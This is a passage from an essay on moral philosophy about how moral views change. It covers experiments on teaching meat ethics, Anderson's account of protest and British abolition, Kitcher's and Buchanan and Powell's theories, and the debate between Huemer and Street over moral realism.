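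Schwitzgebel then helped run a better test, published under the same title. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students in four philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article by Rachels against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it for fifty minutes, and could watch a short film at home. The other group did the same with an article by Singer on giving to charity. Cokelet and Singer expected the first group to buy less meat afterwards, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

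They obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a threshold meant to exclude most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. In an anonymous questionnaire, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

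The effect lasted for at least several weeks, but it was modest. Many students seem to have eaten slightly less meat, and only one clearly changed from buying meat to buying none. Students' opinions were also only weakly related to what they bought. In a separate test using $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, 10 per cent of each group chose a meal without meat, but too few students used the vouchers for this to be strong evidence. Studying the arguments about charity, if anything, made students less inclined to say that they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries.

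The teaching assistants for the meat classes were all vegetarians, so students may have been copying them or responding to the film. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, tried to rule out both explanations. This time 730 students read Rachels's article, about half of them saw the film in class, and most of the teaching assistants ate meat. The proportion who thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and the film made no detectable difference to the increase.

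The researchers had receipts for only 113 of these students, whom they compared with 226 others who had not taken the classes.

| Share of purchases containing meat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Students who took the classes, all purchases | 30% | 23% |
| Those who saw the film | 30% | 21% |
| Those who did not see the film | 30% | 25% |
| Comparison students | 31% | 30% |

The result for students who did not see the film is the best evidence that reading and discussion are enough to change conduct, but it barely reached statistical significance. When the researchers counted only purchases of at least $4.99, they detected no effect in this group. The comparison students were also not a random half of the same classes. Both studies make it likely that a class on meat ethics can change what students eat, at least in southern California. It is much less clear how much of the change is due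 to argument. One teaching assistant reported that when she invited students to pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, one stood up and pledged aloud, which seemed to encourage the others.

### Do ethicists behave better?

Years of moral argument do not seem to make professional ethicists behave better than other professors, even if an hour of it can change what students eat. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared the two groups on many kinds of behaviour, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues summarise the results. Ethicists were no better at giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails or keeping in touch with their mothers. They were as likely as others to steal library books, and German ethicists in the 1930s were as likely as other professors to join the Nazi party.

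The ethicists also reported eating meat about as often as other professors, although they were much more likely to call it wrong. But when Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries, the ethicists reported eating less meat than the other professors, though they behaved no better in most other respects.

Kumar and May reply that ethicists spend more time on questions of public policy than on library books, and that skill in argument also makes people good at finding excuses. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile the findings with their own experiments. Ethicists may behave like their colleagues whatever they come to believe, or philosophy may have changed them as much as it ever will by the time they graduate.

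The studies of ethicists count against the hope that moral argument will reliably make people behave better. They count less against the hope that it improves moral knowledge, because an ethicist who thinks eating meat is wrong and eats it anyway may well have the right belief but lack the motivation to act on it. Her arguments could still help others, for example if they persuaded a legislator to change the law on factory farms.

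### Biased starting points

Reflective equilibrium begins with judgements people already hold, many of which may be prejudices. Richard Brandt objected that someone's confidence in a moral belief is no reason to think it credible. Making people's beliefs fit together may only give them a more coherent set of errors. Singer argues that people recoil from pushing someone in front of a trolley because their ancestors lived with violence at close quarters, and that this gives no reason to think pushing is worse than pulling a switch. Philosophical training may not help much. Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that professional philosophers' verdicts depended on the order and wording of the cases, even when the philosophers specialised in the topic.

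Defenders reply that a wide equilibrium includes what psychologists know about bias. If a philosopher learns that the order of the cases affected her verdict, she can try them in a different order or trust the verdict less. Singer objects that a method able to absorb every criticism in this way is almost empty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon thinks this objection is largely correct but not very damaging. The method still rules out treating any class of judgements as beyond question from the start, or ignoring any class of considered judgements altogether.

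This is a good reply where people know about their bias, but the slaveholders of the last section did not know about theirs. Rawls's filter for considered judgements may even make such errors harder to correct. He proposed leaving out judgements that people make hesitantly or when they are upset. Huck Finn was upset when he protected Jim, had no confidence that he was right, and was sure that he ought to turn Jim in. The filter would exclude the one response that could have corrected his principles. Joseph Raz and others have criticised it for reasons like this. It seems better to include hesitant judgements and see whether anything supports them.

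### Reasoning as a defence of intuitions

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks that people usually reach moral verdicts by quick intuition and then look for arguments to defend them, as a lawyer would. In his best-known experiments, participants read about taboo acts that seemed to harm nobody, such as an adult brother and sister having sex once, in secret and with contraception. Many condemned the acts and kept condemning them after they ran out of reasons. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

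Kumar and May think the participants may have had reasons they found hard to put into words. Some may have believed that incest is wrong because it risks harm, even if it does none in a particular case. Others may have applied the rule against incest correctly but been unable to explain the rule itself, which moral philosophers also find difficult. Kumar and May add that most people can easily say why assault or theft is wrong. They also report an experiment in which participants became more tolerant of incest between consenting adults after reading an argument that evolution had produced their aversion to it. So argument can change at least some people's moral judgments, even about a taboo.

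Haidt has a stronger case when people reason alone, and he accepts that they can change one another's intuitions by talking. Kumar and May describe Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a small congregation notorious for picketing military funerals with signs condemning gay people. She defended the church on Twitter for years against people who pointed out contradictions in its beliefs, and in 2012 she left. She says that she listened because some of these critics were friendly, but that she might never have changed her mind without their arguments. She learned from the exchange even though both sides were defending what they already believed. In a society whose members all share the same intuition, nobody would argue against it.

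### Disagreement among experts

If argument leads towards moral truth, the people who argue most about morality should gradually come to agree. The 2020 PhilPapers survey, by David Bourget and David Chalmers, covered nearly 1,800 English-speaking philosophers. About 37 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32 per cent towards deontology, which starts from duties and rights, and 31 per cent towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Some chose more than one. Philosophers were still far from agreement 36 years after Parfit wrote, though mathematicians have taken far longer to solve some problems.

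Philosophers agree more about particular cases than about theories. Roughly 82 per cent thought abortion in the first three months permissible, and 75 per cent thought capital punishment impermissible. Their agreement could reflect the politics of university departments as much as the force of argument. But it means that people can agree on what to do without agreeing on the ultimate reason, and a government deciding whether to keep the death penalty doesn't need to know whether consequentialism is true.

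Scanlon advises people who reach different equilibria to go back and find where their reasoning diverged. They may have started from different judgements, or one may have considered a principle that the other overlooked, and either may then decide that she made a mistake. But this takes time, and both may still be satisfied with every step they took. In the survey, about 48 per cent of philosophers thought it permissible to eat animals in ordinary circumstances, and roughly 45 per cent favoured vegetarianism or veganism. The question did not single out factory farms, where agreement might be greater. Still, Singer published *Animal Liberation* in 1975, and after 45 years of argument the profession was almost evenly divided.

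## How protest, experience and living conditions change morality

Argument seems to have persuaded even fewer slaveholders than philosophers who eat meat. Before the Civil War, American slaveholders argued at length that the people they owned were happier than wage workers in the North, whose employers dismissed them whenever trade was bad. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, interviewed in the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), thinks many of them were sincere, but that power had biased their moral judgement and it took resistance to correct it. Philip Kitcher explains moral change by the problems people have in living together, and Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell explain it largely by how safe people are. All of these accounts could be partly right, but they imply different things about how growing power affects morality.

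### Anderson on power and resistance

Anderson holds that the principles of right and wrong are those everybody could agree to live by, which is a form of constructivism. Philosophers can't discover by themselves what other people could accept, because they are few and unlike most of humanity. She also distrusts their imaginary cases. In an article on abortion, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined people growing from seeds that drift in through the window and take root in the carpet. Anderson replies that if human beings reproduced like that, society would be so different that nobody knows which rules would suit it. People often regret careful decisions about their own lives, so they have even less reason to trust their judgment of a case they will never face.

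She proposes that people test moral rules by living under them and seeing whether everyone affected can accept the results. John Dewey and other pragmatists recommended such "experiments in living". But powerful people can impose rules that suit themselves and ignore anyone who complains. The pesticide director can leave the villagers' letters unanswered for years, but once they have blocked the road to her factory, she will find it harder to believe that they accept the arrangement.

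Anderson calls this kind of resistance contention. It includes strikes, boycotts, petitions and disobedience, and it provides information as well as pressure. Enslaved people kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south to be enslaved, so the slaveholders' claim about happiness was almost certainly false. Anderson compares contention with the double-blind trials that protect medical researchers from wishful thinking. Removing a known bias makes a conclusion more reliable, though it does not guarantee that the conclusion is true.

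A moral realist can accept most of this, since protests reveal harms that the powerful have overlooked. Anderson's constructivism gives protest a more direct role, because the refusal of hundreds of thousands of people to live under a rule is itself strong evidence that not everybody could agree to it. However, slaveholders also refused to live under abolition, and white Southerners later organised against desegregation. Anderson can answer that they were protecting a privilege, which is the bias she wants to correct. That is a good answer, but it means somebody has to judge why people are protesting as well as how many there are.

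### The British campaign against slavery

John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained a slave ship before he became a priest. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a blog post about one of Anderson's lectures, says that Newton was deeply religious and had no scruples about the slave trade at the time. He looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

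Many of Newton's contemporaries already disapproved of slavery. The historian Christopher Brown says in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that antislavery feeling was widespread in Britain by the 1780s, but that people who were horrified by what they learned usually did nothing about it. He compares them to people today who think killing animals for food is cruel but still eat meat. Much of the change therefore had to be in people's motivation to act.

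Brown thinks the American Revolution made a campaign against slavery possible. British writers blamed American planters for slavery, and American patriots blamed British merchants. Neither side did much about it at first, but each had admitted that slavery was something to be blamed for. Meanwhile, the old legal defence that slaves were prisoners of a just war, whose captors had spared their lives, had come to look like a convenient fiction.

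In 1787, a group founded a society to abolish the slave trade, with Quakers doing much of the organising. Its most energetic member, Thomas Clarkson, was in his twenties and hoped to make his name. The abolitionists distributed a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold, which showed the public conditions it had preferred not to think about. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) recounts that local groups across the country sent Parliament large numbers of petitions, and people of different classes and religions stopped buying sugar grown by slaves.

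In 1792 the House of Commons voted to end the slave trade gradually, but the Lords delayed the measure and it never became law. A conservative backlash against the French Revolution then halted the campaign for some years. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807.

Most abolitionists had expected slavery itself to decline once the trade stopped. When it did not, they asked for a register of slaves to prevent smuggling, and then for kinder treatment. Caribbean slaveholders refused to cooperate, so the abolitionists demanded gradual, and eventually immediate, emancipation. At Christmas 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica rose in revolt. The revolt failed, but it made slavery look expensive and dangerous to maintain, and in 1833 Parliament passed an act to abolish it.

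### What argument did and did not do

Anderson argues that the usual methods of moral philosophy did little to change slaveholders' minds. Abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule and to the equality of all people before God, but slaveholders accepted both and denied that they ruled out slavery. Asking a slaveholder to imagine being a slave didn't help much either if he thought Africans were suited to slavery and he was not. Reflective equilibrium did not clearly favour the abolitionists, because many abolitionists shared the slaveholders' racist and biblical premises. The historian Alec Ryrie's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (2015) describes how some Protestants defended slavery more idealistically as others attacked it more forcefully.

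Argument also misled people who opposed slavery. The French philosopher Condorcet thought that women should have equal rights at once, because denying them those rights wronged them. He thought slavery wronged slaves too, but because he feared for the economy and the slaveholders' fortunes, he proposed a process that would have kept most slaves in slavery for decades. Anderson attributes the difference to bias, and a better explanation is hard to find.

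Even so, this evidence does not show that argument was useless, because it comes mainly from people whose wealth depended on slavery. Most of the Britons who signed petitions owned no slaves. Argument may persuade such bystanders fairly well, and they can then put pressure on those who profit. Some slaveholders also changed their minds. In 1835, an antislavery argument shook William Brisbane, a South Carolina planter and minister whom Anderson (2014) discusses in *The Quest for Free Labor*. He kept trying to justify slavery for a time, but later freed the people he owned and became an abolitionist.

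### Emancipation as an experiment

The colonial secretary, Edward Stanley, told Parliament that abolition would be a "mighty experiment". Its most disputed part was apprenticeship, which was meant to ease the transition and keep labour on the sugar estates (King's Collections, *The apprenticeship system*). When the act took effect in August 1834, only children under six became free at once (Roderick McDonald, *Between Slavery and Freedom*). Everyone else had to work for their former owners as "apprentices" for another four to six years. The government gave the enslaved people nothing, but it compensated slaveholders for their property, including about £6 million to those in Jamaica (Griffith-Hughes, 2003, *A Mighty Experiment*).

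The apprentices denied that they needed training for work they had done all their lives. They protested, and some gave testimony about floggings and the treadmill. James Williams, an apprentice in Jamaica, published an account that British campaigners circulated. The apprenticeship system ended under this pressure in 1838, two years early for field workers.

Planters and officials tended to judge emancipation by sugar exports, and by that measure it went badly. In 1853, the Westminster Review called it a "great philanthropic experiment" and discussed it alongside distress in Jamaica. But many freed people did not want to grow sugar for somebody else. Country Studies describes how they founded free villages, pooled their money to buy bankrupt estates, or farmed vacant land. The fall in exports was partly a sign that they were using their freedom. It was also a poor test of free labour, because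 from 1846 Parliament removed the duties that had protected West Indian sugar from competitors who still used slaves.

Anderson draws her main lesson from this dispute. White abolitionists had mostly understood freedom as working for wages. In Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, freed people fought over the terms of their work, and she argues that they won more freedom than the abolitionists' arguments would have given them. They also partly corrected racist beliefs about what black people could do. In *The Experiment and Its Challenges*, Gabriel (2023) similarly finds that black West Indians forced American abolitionists to examine the limits of their ideas about free labour.

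Britain did not apply what it had learned about slavery very well to the next case. Planters wanted to bring in workers from Africa and Asia on long contracts. *Emancipation to Indenture* reports that the Colonial Office rejected such public schemes before 1840 on humane grounds. Governments later allowed them, and historians have called the result "a new system of slavery". Some officials evidently saw the resemblance, but many people who knew slavery was wrong seem to have lacked the moral understanding to object to something similar.

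### When protest fails

Enslaved people resisted in many earlier societies without ending slavery. In its summary of Brown's views, the podcast 80,000 Hours says that no lasting campaign against slavery existed anywhere before the British one, and infers that abolition was not inevitable. If it had been, several such campaigns would probably have started independently. Resistance was important in Britain's colonies, but the enslaved people there needed allies with votes, money and a free press.

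Those allies were also less attentive to the people being wronged than Anderson's model requires. Brown says that hardly any of the abolitionists asked enslaved people what they wanted, and that nearly all expected freed slaves to go on working much as before. Most did not oppose racism. They still helped to end slavery, so a movement can apparently correct a great wrong even if much of the prejudice behind it remains.

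Power can help a moral change spread once the powerful have accepted it. After 1815 Britain used diplomacy and its navy against other countries' slave trades, and Brown doubts that Portugal, France or the Netherlands would have acted without this pressure. But he goes too far in saying that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force, because enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom in a revolution that began in 1791, long before Britain ended slavery in its own colonies.

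Protest by the victims isn't the only way to correct the powerful. Animals, small children and people not yet born can't organise a boycott, but advocates can evidently speak for such groups, since many countries have laws against cruelty to animals and child labour. An advocate who misunderstands those she speaks for may never find out, though, because they can't contradict her. This is a serious gap in Anderson's account as a remedy for new powers, because those powers often affect the distant future.

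### Moody-Adams on concepts people already have

Michele Moody-Adams thinks that social movements do some of the work usually credited to philosophers. Her 2022 book, *Making Space for Justice*, describes movements from abolitionism to #MeToo as sources of "constructive moral inquiry". In a 1999 article, *The Idea of Moral Progress*, she had argued that people make progress in moral belief mainly by understanding more deeply the moral concepts they already have, and progress in practice by building that understanding into their conduct and institutions.

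The abolitionists' seal, for example, showed a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" British Christians already believed they had duties to their brothers, and the abolitionists wanted them to see that enslaved people were among those brothers. On this view, reformers don't need to persuade anyone to adopt an unfamiliar morality, which makes moral change seem less mysterious and makes it easier to explain how people can criticize their own society.

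But slaveholders also claimed to be faithfully applying familiar concepts, such as property and liberty. Someone has to explain why extending brotherhood to slaves deepened that concept, while extending property rights to human beings corrupted the concept of property. The explanation will probably mention what slavery did to people, and much of the justification will then rest on those effects. Her account also fits some new powers better than others. The concept of fairness extends naturally to people born in eighty years' time. It is less obvious which existing concept we could use to decide whether to slow ageing indefinitely, as in Jonas's example.

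### Kitcher on morality as problem-solving

In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher suggests that our ancestors cared about one another enough to live in small groups but not enough to live in them peacefully. They often ignored their companions' needs, quarrelled, and spent a great deal of time making up. At least 50,000 years ago, people began to agree on rules, such as sharing food, that made them act as if they cared more. Groups tried different rules, and the more successful rules tended to spread. Kitcher calls the underlying problem "altruism failure" and treats morality as a social technology for remedying it.

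On this account, people can make moral progress by solving the problems they have, without working towards a fixed goal, just as doctors can make progress by curing diseases without any idea of perfect health. Solving one problem often creates another. For example, rules that divide up labour can make a group richer but leave some members with much better lives than others.

Kitcher thinks that past progress was mostly slow and dependent on luck, and in *Moral Progress* (2021) he proposes a more deliberate method. When somebody complains of being wronged, people should ask what they would conclude in an ideal discussion. This discussion would include the perspectives of everyone affected, and its participants would use the best available information, engage with each other's wishes, and look for an outcome they could all live with. Real discussions fall well short of this, but he thinks that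 people can improve them, and that societies should set up institutions to look for complaints instead of waiting until victims force others to listen.

The pesticide sale meets none of these conditions. The villagers are absent, nobody has tested the soil, and the director isn't looking for an outcome the villagers could accept. The company can also use Kitcher's method to work out what to do next, which it couldn't do with Haldane's advice to adjust morality to power.

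The most serious objection is that people can solve a problem without doing right. A ruler might end decades of conflict between two peoples by expelling one of them. A caste system might keep the peace for centuries if those at the bottom learned to think they belonged there. Kitcher can reply that conflict is only a symptom of a failure of altruism, and that expelling people or teaching them to be content does not correct that failure. He takes seriously the danger that people will learn to be content with their place. Some women accepted that their place was in the home, so merely asking them what they wanted would have revealed no problem. He wants people to examine the roles that society assigns them and to learn from those who have tried to live differently.

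These replies work, but they rely on more than morality's function of keeping groups together. They also assume that everybody's needs deserve a response, including those of outsiders the group could safely ignore. Early bands may have had little choice but to listen to their own members, because they needed every adult. As with Singer's argument, that pressure weakens when a state or company doesn't need the people it harms, and Kitcher's account of morality's origin doesn't explain why it should still listen to them. He needs a moral reason for that, and his critics can fairly ask where he gets it.

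### Buchanan and Powell on safety and moral concern

Persson and Savulescu think evolution left people with morals suited to small groups. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell accept that early human groups often had good reason to be wary of outsiders, who might attack them, infect them with unfamiliar diseases or compete for scarce food. But they deny that this made people's moral concern narrow by nature. They point out that many people now believe in human rights and care about animals, although neither would have helped a prehistoric band beat its neighbours.

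They suggest that moral concern adapts to circumstances, much as some water fleas grow a defensive helmet only if they detect chemicals from predators. In their view, people who grow up with signs of danger from outsiders develop a narrow, suspicious morality, while people who grow up in safety can develop a more inclusive one. In *Agency in progress*, Bina (2023) also rejects what he calls the "hard-wiring" thesis, and argues that social and educational conditions can greatly change how people reason and whom they care about.

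Safety makes a wider morality possible, but people still need arguments, movements and institutions to develop one. Buchanan and Powell can therefore accept that the protest Anderson describes and the reasoning Singer describes both change morality, but they expect both to widen concern further in a safe and prosperous society than in a frightened one.

It also predicts that moral gains can be lost. If war, epidemics or hunger return, concern should narrow again, even among people who once held inclusive views. The mere belief that they are in danger should have the same effect, which would explain why propagandists so often compare a minority to vermin or disease, as the Nazis did with Jews, or accuse it of taking other people's food and jobs.

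### The evidence on threat and security

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart surveyed values around the world for decades and found that people who grow up taking survival for granted tend to be more tolerant of outsiders and more supportive of equality for women and gay people. This fits Buchanan and Powell's account well, although safe countries also tend to have better schools and freer newspapers, and tolerance may itself make a country safer. The setback to British abolitionism after the French Revolution also fits their account, if fear of revolution made any reform look dangerous.

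The evidence about disease is weaker than it once appeared. Several studies found that countries with more infectious disease had more authoritarian politics and stronger loyalty to the group. In *Parasites and politics* (2018), Lindell Bromham and colleagues pointed out that neighbouring countries share much of their history as well as their diseases, so they are not independent evidence. After allowing for this, they found that the association with authoritarianism was weak or absent, and that disease explained loyalty to the group no better than climate or population size did. In a 2016 survey of people in 30 countries, Joshua Tybur and colleagues found that avoidance of infection was more closely associated with attachment to tradition than with support for hierarchy between groups. Fear of disease may therefore make people cling to their own customs more than it makes them hostile to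 foreigners.

Some historical cases also fit the theory poorly. Brown notes that the British campaign against the slave trade began when the trade was at its height, and the merchants who ran it were among the most comfortable people in the country, yet safety evidently did not make them generous. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, only three years after the most destructive war in history. Buchanan and Powell could reply that safety alone was not enough in the first case, and that the danger had passed in the second. Both replies are reasonable, but with enough replies like these the theory would fit any outcome. A fair test would have to measure how threatened people felt before anyone knew how their morals would change.

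Reviewing work by Seymour Drescher, the historian Allen Guelzo reports that abolitionists pressed on out of ideological conviction, even though statistics suggested that slave plantations were well suited to certain climates and crops. This view contradicts the simpler economic explanation that Britain gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. A more plausible economic explanation is that industrial growth gave influence to people who had no money in slavery and did not share the old elite's values. Living conditions would then have changed who had influence, as well as how safe people felt.

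### How technology changes moral norms

New powers can also change morality by altering what people can do and what they must give up to do it. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022) examines four examples. It takes no position on whether the changes were for the better, and doesn't claim that technology alone caused any of them.

The contraceptive pill became available in the early 1960s and gave women a reliable way to have sex without becoming pregnant. The share of Americans who thought sex before marriage "not wrong at all" rose from 29 per cent in the early 1970s to 55 per cent by the 2010s. People had objected to it partly because it might produce a child whom nobody was ready to raise. The pill greatly weakened that objection, much as hygiene had weakened the case for resignation in Haldane's epidemic. The pill also helped to separate sex from reproduction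 in people's minds, which undermined one argument against homosexuality.

The pill was partly a result of moral change as well as a cause of it. The campaigner Margaret Sanger had spent decades promoting birth control, and her organisation and the philanthropist Katherine McCormick helped pay for the research. Other causes of that change included women's paid work and growing individualism.

Duelling may have declined in Britain partly because pistols replaced swords. Fencing took years of training that mainly aristocrats received, but a merchant could learn to fire a pistol. According to Hopster and colleagues, duelling lost its appeal to gentlemen once tradesmen could do it too. The evidence for this is disputed, since London records suggest that most duellists were still gentlemen. If the account is right, though, a bad practice ended largely because of snobbery. In The New York Review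 of Books, a review of Kwame Anthony Appiah's work on the subject similarly concludes that changes in class and public opinion gave the old moral arguments against duelling more force.

The plough seems to have made men and women less equal. It needed more upper-body strength than the hoe and was harder to use while looking after children, so men did more of the farming and women more of the housework. Societies whose ancestors used ploughs still have slightly less equal views about women on average, and fewer women in paid work and parliament, even when researchers allow for income, religion and much else. The effect is small, but it has lasted longer than the conditions that produced it.

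Technology can both hinder and encourage moral change. Antibiotics and vaccines made factory farming possible, and its sheds hide the animals from the people who eat them, while campaigners use phones and social media to show what happens inside. Concern for animals has grown in Europe and North America since the 1960s, and so has meat production. Hopster and colleagues think that good artificial meat could turn more people against factory farming, because people find it easier to admit that a practice is wrong when they would lose little by giving it up. Haslanger (2023), in *Situated Knowledge and Situated Values*, imagines that people might instead stop thinking of chicken as food because farmers use steroids and antibiotics so heavily.

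These examples only partly support the hope that morality will keep up with power. Someone who gives up meat because a substitute tastes as good is behaving better, and may become more willing to consider what was wrong with the farms. But the plough example shows that people can also adapt their moral views to whatever a technology makes convenient.

### How power can widen moral concern and narrow it again

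If Buchanan and Powell are right, growing power can itself help moral concern keep up. Vaccines, reliable harvests and better medicine have removed many of the dangers that make people suspicious of outsiders, which makes it easier to care about strangers. Persson and Savulescu treat growing power mainly as a test that human motives are likely to fail, but on Buchanan and Powell's view it can also improve those motives.

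The same mechanism can work in reverse. A power that brings insecurity, such as a cheap way to make a plague, might lead people to distrust foreigners just when they most need to cooperate with them. Each country's attempt to protect itself may then frighten the others. The reversal could also be faster than the improvement. Inglehart thought values change mainly as people who grew up in safety replace their elders, which takes decades, but a terrorist attack can frighten a country within hours.

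The moral effect of greater security also depends on who gains it. A rich country that builds sea walls while its emissions flood a poor one makes itself safer and the poor country less safe. Its citizens may become more generous, by Buchanan and Powell's mechanism, but by Anderson's they may also have less reason to listen to the people they have harmed, who can do nothing to them.

This account is also a problem for Jonas, who wanted people to cultivate fear of what technology might do. He meant fear for future generations, which is quite different from fear of one's neighbours. But a government that warns its citizens about engineered diseases may produce both, particularly if it tells them which country the diseases are likely to come from.

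## Whether moral change is growth in knowledge

A moral view can spread because of a contraceptive pill, a powerful navy or the snobbery of duellists, and none of these has much to do with whether the view is true. Most people still think their society's views on slavery and torture are better than those of 1700, not just different. But people in almost any age could say something similar, because they judge the past by their own values, which earlier societies shared less than they do.

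Even random changes in a society's values look like progress to its later members. Suppose that every ten years a society tosses a coin to decide whether its values move one step left or right along a line. After a thousand years, a historian there will typically find that the values of a thousand years ago were about ten steps from her own, and those of 250 years ago about five. Her ancestors therefore seem to have been moving towards the truth.

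### Telling discovery from drift

We therefore need evidence that does not depend on our approving of the moral beliefs we now hold. We can ask whether people who reason independently converge on the new belief, whether informed people ever go back to the old one, and whether the new belief's truth helps explain why it spread.

The belief that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old passes all three tests. Scientists all over the world accept it, and those who understand the evidence don't return to earlier estimates. The Earth's age also helps explain the belief, because if the planet were much younger, scientists would have measured different proportions of radioactive elements in its rocks.

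The evidence that societies independently concluded that slavery is wrong is weaker. Every country has now outlawed slavery, but many did so under pressure from Britain. The enslaved people of Haiti rebelled without Britain's help, but they hardly needed a theory to know that their own enslavement was wrong.

The evidence on whether people go back is better, but not perfect. Napoleon restored slavery in French colonies in 1802, eight years after the revolutionary government had abolished it, and the group calling itself Islamic State openly revived it in 2014. Neither looks much like a change of mind by people who had fairly weighed the case against slavery. John Newton and William Brisbane, who had both profited from slavery, did not return to defending it after turning against it. But people can refuse to go back simply because they have got used to something, as the contented student in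 Haldane's lecture had. Their refusal is the strongest evidence when they have lived under both arrangements, as freed slaves had.

It is much harder to say whether the wrongness of slavery helps explain why people came to believe that slavery is wrong. A radioactive rock affects a measuring instrument, but wrongness does not seem to affect anything in that way.

### Huemer's argument from the liberal trend

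Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that moral truth can still explain the change. He points out that abolition was part of a much wider shift over the centuries, in which people also turned against torture, conquest, racial segregation and keeping women from voting. In 1804 the American vice president killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over disparaging remarks, and it is hard to imagine respected politicians doing that now. Huemer calls these changes liberal, meaning that they recognise people as moral equals, respect the dignity of the individual, and oppose needless violence and coercion.

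He thinks that evolution cannot explain the trend. If liberal values helped people have more surviving children, they should have appeared long before recorded history. If they did not, evolution explains only the old illiberal values, and a realist can agree that those were a bias. Nor does he think the trend can be explained by liberal values having only recently started to help people reproduce, since Americans gave up legal segregation within a generation and there is no reason to think that racists stopped having children in the 1960s.

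The same genes might also produce different values in different conditions, as Buchanan and Powell believe. Huemer considers a version of this idea in which people become liberal once they are safe and prosperous. He sees no reason for evolution to have produced such a mechanism, and he notes that past aristocrats were safe and rich but illiberal. He dismisses the idea too quickly, because wariness of outsiders is useful mainly where they are dangerous, and Buchanan and Powell never claimed that safety was enough by itself.

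Culture can change much faster than genes, but Huemer thinks this leaves unexplained why cultures changed in this direction. If slavery ended because industry made it unprofitable, it would be a coincidence that people also came to favour votes for women and to think war less glorious. He thinks so many changes, all in the same direction and in nearly every country, need a common explanation.

In his own explanation, Huemer assumes that people can grasp some moral truths by reason, as they grasp truths of mathematics. Emotion and upbringing interfere, but less with some people than with others, so at any time a few people understand morality slightly better than their neighbours. John Locke argued in 1689 that governments should tolerate other religions, but he would not extend this to atheists, who he thought could not be trusted to keep an oath. Once people had accepted Locke's toleration,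 reformers found it easier to include atheists. Huemer thinks that reformers tend to win because they are on average more rational than their opponents, and more likely to be writers, professors or leaders.

If this is right, the injustice of slavery made abolition predictable, even if the injustice did not itself cause anything. Moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is seriously unjust, so people were likely to recognise its injustice eventually. People also tend to abolish what they regard as seriously unjust, so they were likely to abolish slavery.

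Huemer's argument depends almost entirely on the claim that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate. A Victorian imperialist could have used the same reasoning to explain why the world was coming to accept empire as just. Huemer's best reply is that liberal beliefs go against the biases we would expect people to have, such as the belief that one's own group matters most, whereas the imperialist's beliefs fit them.

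The trend is also less uniform than Huemer suggests. Most governments now forbid drugs that people could buy freely in 1850, and many use force to stop migrants at borders that were once open. Yet he finds it hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved against the trend. He also wrote that democracy "appears poised to take over the globe", using figures that ended in 2010, but it has not done so.

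### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Huemer's realism requires that people have some ability to detect moral truths, and evolution makes it hard to explain how they would have acquired it. Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses this problem to argue against any view on which truths about value hold independently of all our attitudes, including those we would have after careful reflection.

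Street begins by claiming that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Nearly everyone thinks that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have left fewer descendants, because they would have endangered themselves and attacked their young. Street thinks our ancestors inherited simple tendencies to feel that certain things called for certain responses, rather than complete moral judgements, and that these tendencies shaped the judgements people made later. If we had evolved to be more like lions, males might feel that they ought to kill another male's offspring. Street admits that this evolutionary story is partly speculative, but thinks its outline is secure.

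Realists then have to explain how evolution's influence on our values is related to moral truth. If they say there is no relation, then evolution has pushed our values around much as wind and tides push a boat whose crew hopes to reach Bermuda. The boat might arrive by luck, but it probably won't, and most of our values would likewise probably be wrong.

A realist may answer that people can reflect on their values and correct them. Street replies that we can only test some values against others. If evolution distorted all the values we started with, we have been using some distorted values to correct others. On this view, centuries of moral argument may have made people's opinions more coherent without bringing them any closer to the truth.

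Realists might instead say that evolution favoured people who could recognise moral truths, but Street thinks this is a poor scientific hypothesis. A parent who feels that she must protect her child will leave more descendants whether or not it is true that she must. The feeling helps because it makes her act, much as a reflex makes her pull her hand away from a hot stove. This explanation is simpler and clearer, does not need any independent moral truths, and better accounts for why people have these particular values.

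Street concludes that value depends on our attitudes. A constructivist can say that we have reason to do what our own values would support after full reflection. On this view, evolution supplied the values we start from, so there is no lucky coincidence to explain. However, this seems to imply that intelligent creatures descended from something like lions could be right to kill a rival's young, if their values still supported it after full reflection.

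### How realists reply

Some realists defend the hypothesis that Street rejects. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to this hypothesis are flawed and that evolution could have made our moral attitudes follow moral facts.

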